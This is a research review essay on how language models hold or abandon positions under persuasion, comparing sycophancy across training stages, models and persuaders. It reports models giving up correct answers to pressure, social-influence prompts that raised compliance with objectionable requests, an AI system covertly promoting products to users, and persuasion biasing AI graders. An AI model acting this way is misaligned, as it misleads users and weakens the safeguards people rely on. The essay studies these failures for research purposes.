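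Both sides of this comparison are exaggerated. People who follow the same news or trust the same leaders also make mistakes together, and a model rarely accepts an argument in every conversation. But Nogueira and colleagues found that a model that resists one persuader can also resist others. They chose 200 cases in which an assistant already had an opinion and had three models of different ability argue against it. The strongest persuader changed the assistant's verdict in 71% of cases and the other two in about 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking changed their verdicts in only 6 to 27% of cases, whichever model was arguing. Other assistants' verdicts depended more on the persuader. Mistral Large 3 changed its verdict in 94% of cases against the strongest persuader and in 61% against another.

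Different models may also share weaknesses. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), three models played the same personas and each replied three times to the same persuasive messages. Two replies from the same model agreed on whether to accept the message 90 to 97% of the time, and replies from two different models agreed nearly as often, 89 to 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because agreement is high whenever one answer is much more common than the other, and the persona may have determined many of the answers.

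### Sampling, prompts and versions

Random sampling makes copies of a model answer differently, but it gives less protection than it seems to. When copies have the same weights and context, sampling determines which conversations go wrong but not how many to expect. An argument that succeeds 90% of the time will fail in some conversations but still persuade most users' assistants.

Differences in the prompt change the probabilities themselves. Huang and Zhang found almost no relationship between how far models moved when a user stated the opposite opinion and how far they moved when the user only questioned the answer. On GPT-5 mini, a mild opposing opinion had an effect of 38.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for a mild challenge. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opinion. Products also give the same model different instructions,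 and some add notes about the user. A weakness that appears in one product may therefore be absent from another that runs on the same weights.

Versions also change, sometimes without notice. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) measured how often agents in a simulated society gave to a partner they knew nothing about. Within days, the rate rose from about 0.6 to 0.93, although the model's name had not changed. Several effects kept the same direction; for example, giving still fell after a report about the partner. An exact value of p may therefore be out of date within a week, even if the same kind of argument still moves the model. A new version can also add a weakness that affects everyone who uses that version.

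### The same model with and without an argument

To measure an argument's effect on the organiser, a researcher would need to know what she would have said at the same moment without hearing it. Nobody can observe both responses, so psychologists compare groups of people and measure the average difference. Restarting the conversation lets a researcher make the comparison with a single model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and so can't give independent answers to the same question. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this difference between people and models when they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

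Huang and Zhang apply the same idea to pushback. They replay a conversation with the user's line and again with only that line deleted. The effect on a given question is

effect = r(with the line) − r(without it)

where r is the share of replays in which the model abandons its answer. If a model changes its answer in 40% of replays with the line and 26% without it, only 14 points are due to the pushback. Without this control, the other 26 would also look like yielding. On some of the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did change its answer up to 26% of the time when nobody had objected.

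Researchers can also use the replays to distinguish corrections from concessions. When a user stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 51 points more likely to abandon wrong answers than correct ones, and it usually showed a new calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones. The model's weights must stay the same throughout these comparisons, so researchers who use a commercial model should run both conditions over the same period.

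Shared weights help developers as well as persuaders. A developer who finds a weakness can change the training or the instructions, test the change in thousands of conversations and release it to every user at once, whereas a campaign to inoculate people has to reach each of them. But any side effect, such as a new tendency to dismiss sound objections, spreads just as widely, and the correction doesn't reach copies that people downloaded and run themselves.

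The developer may also have the memory that the model lacks. If the developer keeps records of conversations, it can notice that one user has tried the same argument fifty times, even though the model had no sign of this in any single conversation.

### What a stable position could mean

Two models can hold their positions equally often on average and still differ in stability. In an invented example, each model answers 100 questions correctly and then hears a bad argument against each answer. Model A has a 98% chance of keeping each answer. Model B always keeps the same 98 answers and always abandons the other two.

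| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers kept in one conversation, on average | 98% | 98% |
| Answers kept in all of 50 conversations, on average | 36 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Chance of keeping the weakest answer once | 98% | 0% |

Wang separates the variation in a model's results into variation between questions and variation between repeated answers to the same question. Model A's results vary only between repeated answers, so asking several times and taking the most common answer would almost eliminate its errors. Asking again wouldn't help with model B, because all of its variation is between questions, but a developer could find the two weak answers and correct them.

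*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a worst-case measure for multiple-choice questions that a model demonstrably knows. It counts a question as a failure if at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer. This test is stricter than an average, but the result depends on how many opinions the researchers try, since each is another chance to fail.

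Consistency across contexts is a third possibility. Nogueira and colleagues credit an assistant with a position only if its verdict stays on one side whether the user agrees, disagrees or is undecided. They also compare how they classify the assistant when the user asks for its opinion and when the user only argues. Mistral Large 3 looked consistent, with a different classification on only 9 of 38 topics, but mostly because it mirrored the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely mirrored the user, yet its classification differed on 28 topics.

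Some of those differences must be due to chance. Each classification combines three verdicts, one for each kind of user. If each verdict independently had a 79% chance of recurring in a second run, all three would recur on only about half the topics, even if the user behaved the same way. Testing consistency across contexts therefore requires several runs in each context.

The best measure depends on the consequences of a failure. An average is enough for a user who wants to know what to expect from one ordinary conversation. If anyone can try again and a single failure does harm, the chance that the model resists persuasion in all of many conversations matters more. If a trivial rewording reverses the model's answer, we can't call its position stable, however well it scores on either measure. A stable position requires probabilities that stay close together across restarts, wordings and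 users who merely disagree, but still change when a user supplies relevant evidence.

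## Training on human text and human approval

When a model holds or gives up positions in the same way across thousands of separate conversations, its training must be the main cause. Training could produce human-like resistance in a system with no reputation or self to protect, either by leading the model to imitate arguments people have written or by rewarding replies people like. Some developers publish copies of a model from each stage of its training, so researchers can see when each kind of yielding begins.

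### Learning from written arguments

In the longest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

loss = −log P(next piece | text so far; w)

A language model's average prediction loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in that text defend their view 60% of the time when a stranger contradicts them and 30% of the time when a professor does. A model that predicts the text well will defend a view about twice as often against a stranger as against a professor, so it will seem to respect professors.

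The training text also contains examples of people resisting persuasion. *RESPER* (2021), a study of written persuasive conversations, draws on psychology to list moves such as attacking the source, arguing against the content, asking for more information and refusing to engage. A model can learn all of these as patterns of text. But written arguments are a biased sample of human behaviour, because someone who quietly changes her mind or is too tired to reply leaves no text.

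Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested what pretraining alone produces. They compared 13 saved versions of models from five families, including the base models, which have been through pretraining but none of the later stages. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The researchers varied the speaker and measured how far the sentence moved the model:

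push = log(P_own / P_named) without the sentence − log(P_own / P_named) with it

P_own is the probability of the model's own answer, and P_named is the probability of the answer in the sentence. If P_own is 0.80 and P_named is 0.10 without the sentence, and they are 0.60 and 0.30 with it, the push is log 8 − log 2, or about 1.39, although the model's own answer is still more probable.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model already responded more to some speakers than to others. They made ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who usually gets things wrong, on four sets of questions. The difference went in the same direction in the base model and the released model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases. No sentence pushed a model away from the answer that the sentence named, so there was no boomerang effect at any stage.

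Much of this apparent deference to expertise occurs because mentioning an answer's letter in the context makes the model more likely to give that answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B.

### How approval enters training

Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good replies to sample requests. Preference training then makes some replies more likely than others. In a common version, raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns a score r for each reply such that

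P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(r_B − r_A)]

The model then learns to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal solution, the odds of reply A over reply B change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp[(r_A − r_B) / β]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose response A agrees with a mistaken user, response B corrects him, and raters prefer A in 62% of comparisons. This corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. If β is 0.25 and the model agreed 10% of the time before training, it will agree about 45% of the time afterward.

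*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided the main early support for this explanation. It found that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, and that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia describe most of the evidence since then as observational. They propose a change to training that prevents agreement from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary preference training would produce.

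In 2022, however, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency.

### The same models before and after each stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training. They measured how often each model gave up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, agreed with a user's opinion, or, when giving personal advice, validated users and avoided challenging them. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies.

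| Test and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Correct answers, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
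| Personal advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on personal advice. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

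These results don't entirely rule out human approval as a cause. Other models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so the examples could have passed on a tendency to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

Preference training can also have a large effect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 questions it answered correctly, using 11 short challenges such as "Are you sure?" Preference training raised the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer from 12% to 32%. The table shows an increase of only 3.3 points for the same model, perhaps because that test used escalating rebuttals with justifications and citations, and the model often gave in to these even before preference training.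 Both studies found a decrease for Tülu 3.

OLMo 3's tendency to give up correct answers under pressure came from the contrast between two models in its training data, not from approval of agreement. For half of the training pairs, the developers had simply preferred a large Qwen model's replies to a small one's. Blank and colleagues found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones, but the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer under pressure. When the researchers trained only on pairs of this kind, the rate of giving up correct answers was 35%. When they reversed the labels to prefer the small model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

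The type of pressure matters too. When a user objected without giving a reason, the base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their most loosely held answers and 6 to 52% of their most firmly held ones. This tendency to give in began at fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage of training.

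Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 models and, unlike Yao and colleagues, found that most models yielded to pressure before fine-tuning. They wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of the conversation and measured how much more often the model abandoned it after an objection than after a neutral remark. The two studies may disagree because the models had never reached the planted verdicts themselves, or because of what "pretraining" now includes. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points shortly after developers added instructions and replies to the late pretraining data. A base model is therefore not always trained on ordinary human writing alone.

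Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions six released models would yield on. They started with how an earlier version of each model answered without pressure, then added how that version responded to an opposing opinion. This addition removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error when the earlier version was the base model, and 85 to 98% when it was the model after preference training. A model can therefore have a general tendency to yield early in training and develop its particular weaknesses later.

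### Training a model to resist and to accept correction

Developers also train against sycophancy, and some give a model a lasting character meant to withstand pressure. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test of how models respond to misleading arguments and valid corrections. It has 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on academic and professional knowledge and 946 on safety. The researchers kept half of the questions for testing. Models that first answered correctly received three messages arguing for a wrong answer, while those that answered incorrectly received three arguing for the right one. The messages used evidence, logic, authority, emotion or bare repetition.

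GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start and 27.32% after three misleading messages. Tan and colleagues describe this as keeping its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases, but the figure is a share of all the questions, including those it had got wrong from the beginning. It abandoned 51.08% of its correct answers, so it kept about 49%:

55.85% × (1 − 0.5108) ≈ 27.32%

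GPT-4o accepted 85.32% of corrections on knowledge questions but only 26.33% on safety questions. Llama 3.1 8B followed almost any message, accepting 98.74% of corrections on knowledge questions but also changing 96.65% of its correct answers in response to misleading messages.

Tan and colleagues then trained this Llama model in two ways. "Resist" training rewarded the model for refuting misleading messages, and "holistic" training also rewarded it for accepting correct ones. They compared both methods with instructing the model to be cautious and critical.

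| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Safety: corrected | Safety: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious instruction | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist training | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Holistic training | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

"Corrected" is the share of wrong answers that the model changed to the right one, and "misled" is the share of right answers that it gave up. Resist training made the model reject almost everything, as McGuire's inoculation would if it protected false beliefs as well as sound ones. Holistic training raised accuracy on safety questions from 4.21% to 76.54%, measured after misleading messages. Part of that gain came from better first answers, of which 88.98% were correct, up from 72.03%.

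The trained model was still misled on most of the knowledge questions it had answered correctly. One possible reason is that the correct answer to a safety question is recognisably the safe option, whatever the argument says, so the model could learn to move towards safe options without learning to judge arguments. That would not help with questions about law or chemistry, where the correct answer can't be recognised in this way.

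Newer models are not consistently harder to persuade. Wang and Koch found that most newer models were less likely to adopt an invented earlier answer. But in Tan and colleagues' safety test, newer versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen gave up more correct answers than the versions they replaced. Tan and colleagues suspect that preference training is the cause, but they did not compare models before and after it.

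### The "parahuman" view

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, call models "parahuman". They mean that models lack subjective experience but respond systematically to social influence, as people do. One of the researchers, Robert Cialdini, is known for describing principles of influence in people. In 126,000 conversations with three recent reasoning models, applying such principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

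Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why this happens. They think the most plausible explanation is that models first learn from human text, which contains many cases of a social cue followed by a particular response, and that human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative behaviour.

The study compared each persuasive prompt with a similar one that lacked the social cue, which is good evidence that the cue made a difference. The evidence that models respond "as people do" is weaker, because models and people can shift in the same direction while giving very different weight to the same message. It is also possible to comply with a request without changing position.

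### The same arguments, judged by people and models

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compares those weights directly. It uses ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a mark to any reply that changes their view. The researchers formed 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned the mark and one reply to the same post that had not. Eight models played the original poster and judged, for each reply separately, whether it had changed their view.

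The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models matched the poster in 54 to 59% of cases. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

| Type of reply | Persuaded people | Persuaded models (average) |
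|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 41.67% | 24.34% |
| Credibility only | 30.77% | 29.65% |
| Credibility and emotion | 42.86% | 49.08% |
| Logic, credibility and emotion | 57.08% | 65.93% |

The study concludes that models give less weight to emotion and more to credibility than people do. Only about 60 replies relied on emotion alone and about a dozen on credibility alone, so the estimates for those groups are imprecise. People and models showed no real difference in their response to credibility alone, only to replies that combined it with something else. Tan and colleagues provide some support for the finding on emotion, since emotional appeals were the least effective elaborated messages in their test too. People and models also responded differently to originality, as replies that used more new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models.

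All eight models predicted less persuasion when they judged as outside observers whether the poster would change his mind than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer. People tend to err the other way, thinking others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and is more inclined to give in to it.

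The low agreement with people may also have arisen because the model knew the poster only from one post. A human stranger asked to play the same role might have guessed badly too. Without a comparison with such strangers, the result shows that models are poor substitutes for particular people, but not how much they differ from people in general.

### Knowing a tactic and resisting it

In Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, published in 1994, people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics through experience and use that knowledge to deal with influence. Once someone recognises a tactic, the message means something different to her. Suppose the union organiser hears that an offer expires at noon. If she has seen earlier deadlines pass without consequence, she will treat this one as a bargaining move and judge both the offer and the employer accordingly.

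A language model has read far more about bargaining than a human negotiator has, but it has never accepted an offer and later found out that the deadline was false. It may be able to define a false deadline and still fail to notice one in a conversation, because describing a tactic and detecting it are different tasks.

People also often fail to notice persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI system promoted certain products, and only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias. That fell to 14.6% when the system was told to hide its intent. Even in humans, whom the theory describes, recognizing persuasion does not guarantee resistance. Participants largely kept their choices after the researchers revealed the persuasion, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews similar evidence that disclosing AI involvement tends to change how people evaluate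 content more than what they do with it.

Meincke and colleagues observed that models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt in their written reasoning. To find out whether this helped, one would have to compare similar conversations in which the model did and did not identify the attempt.

Researchers have mostly tested the easier approach of telling the model to be on its guard. Zhao and colleagues told models to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims, and the models were persuaded clearly less often. But in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), an instruction to ignore persuasive language helped only partly, and step-by-step reasoning tended to make the bias worse. In Tan and colleagues' test, the instruction to be cautious barely changed Llama's answers to knowledge questions. On safety questions, it reduced harmful changes of answer and increased useful ones, so it did more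 than make the model generally suspicious.

To test recognition itself, a researcher would first ask the model, in a separate conversation, to name the tactic in each message. The researcher would then present the messages without any warning and check whether the model resisted those whose tactics it could identify. Some messages should pair an obvious tactic with a sound argument, because a tactic can rest on a true claim, as when an offer really does expire at noon.

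### Three explanations and their predictions

A model could look like a person who resists some arguments and accepts others because it imitates human text, because it was rewarded for human approval, or because it changes its position by as much as the evidence warrants. People sometimes do the last of these too, so a model that did it would resemble them without copying them.

| What a researcher could vary | Imitation | Reward for approval | Sensible updating |
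|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | Yielding is present after pretraining | Yielding appears or grows with preference training | Answers follow evidence better as the model becomes more capable |
| Who makes the claim | Influence follows the habits of people in the text | The user has more influence than an equally reliable third party | Influence follows reliability |
| How firmly the model holds its answer | Effect depends on what people in the text do | The model yields even when its answer is firm | The same evidence overturns loose answers more often |
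| Whether the argument is sound | Bad arguments work if they work on people | Soundness matters little if agreement pleases the user | Only sound arguments have a large effect |

Bayes' rule gives a precise version of the prediction about firmness. In logarithms, it says

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement would be if the named answer were correct than if the model's own answer were. A given statement should therefore produce the same push however firmly the model holds its answer, and the answer should change only when the push exceeds its lead over the named answer. Yao and colleagues' results roughly fit this when they put the statement before the question. The push varied by at most a factor of two or three, while the lead grew several-fold from the least firm answers to the firmest.

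But the size of the shift in models' answers doesn't fit sensible updating. Merely mentioning an option had a substantial effect, though a mention is no evidence for it. The sentence with the strongest effect was the user insisting on an answer, which moved models more than a specialist professor's plain statement did, even though an insistent user is not a better authority than a specialist. Reward for approval can't be the origin of this ranking, since it was already present in the base models. Imitation could explain it if people in the training text often give way to insistence, but nobody has tested this by changing the text.

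The models behaved differently when the same claim came after they had answered. OLMo 2 then gave up all of its firmest answers when a user named an alternative, and Mistral's and Llama's released models gave up nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a user's unsupported opinion is rarely strong enough evidence to overturn a firm answer as easily as a weakly held one. But Qwen 2.5 kept about three-quarters of its firmest answers. Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma overreacts to opposing advice is also evidence against sensible updating, as is a 2026 study by Atwell and colleagues that compared sycophantic models with a Bayesian standard.

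Reward for approval fits compliance in conversation better, and it also fits the finding that a model is persuaded less when it judges as an observer, with nobody to please. It fits less well with OLMo 3, where preference training increased yielding even though the preferred replies agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. A model can acquire the habit of yielding from another model whose replies were better in other respects, without any person rewarding agreement.

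Researchers could distinguish the explanations more clearly by changing one stage of training and holding the others fixed. They could pretrain two small models on the same text, except that in one version people who give in to insistence ask for a reason instead. Both models would then go through identical fine-tuning and preference training. If they still responded differently to pressure afterwards, imitation would have a lasting effect on that behaviour. If the difference disappeared, the later stages would determine the behaviour regardless of the pretraining text.
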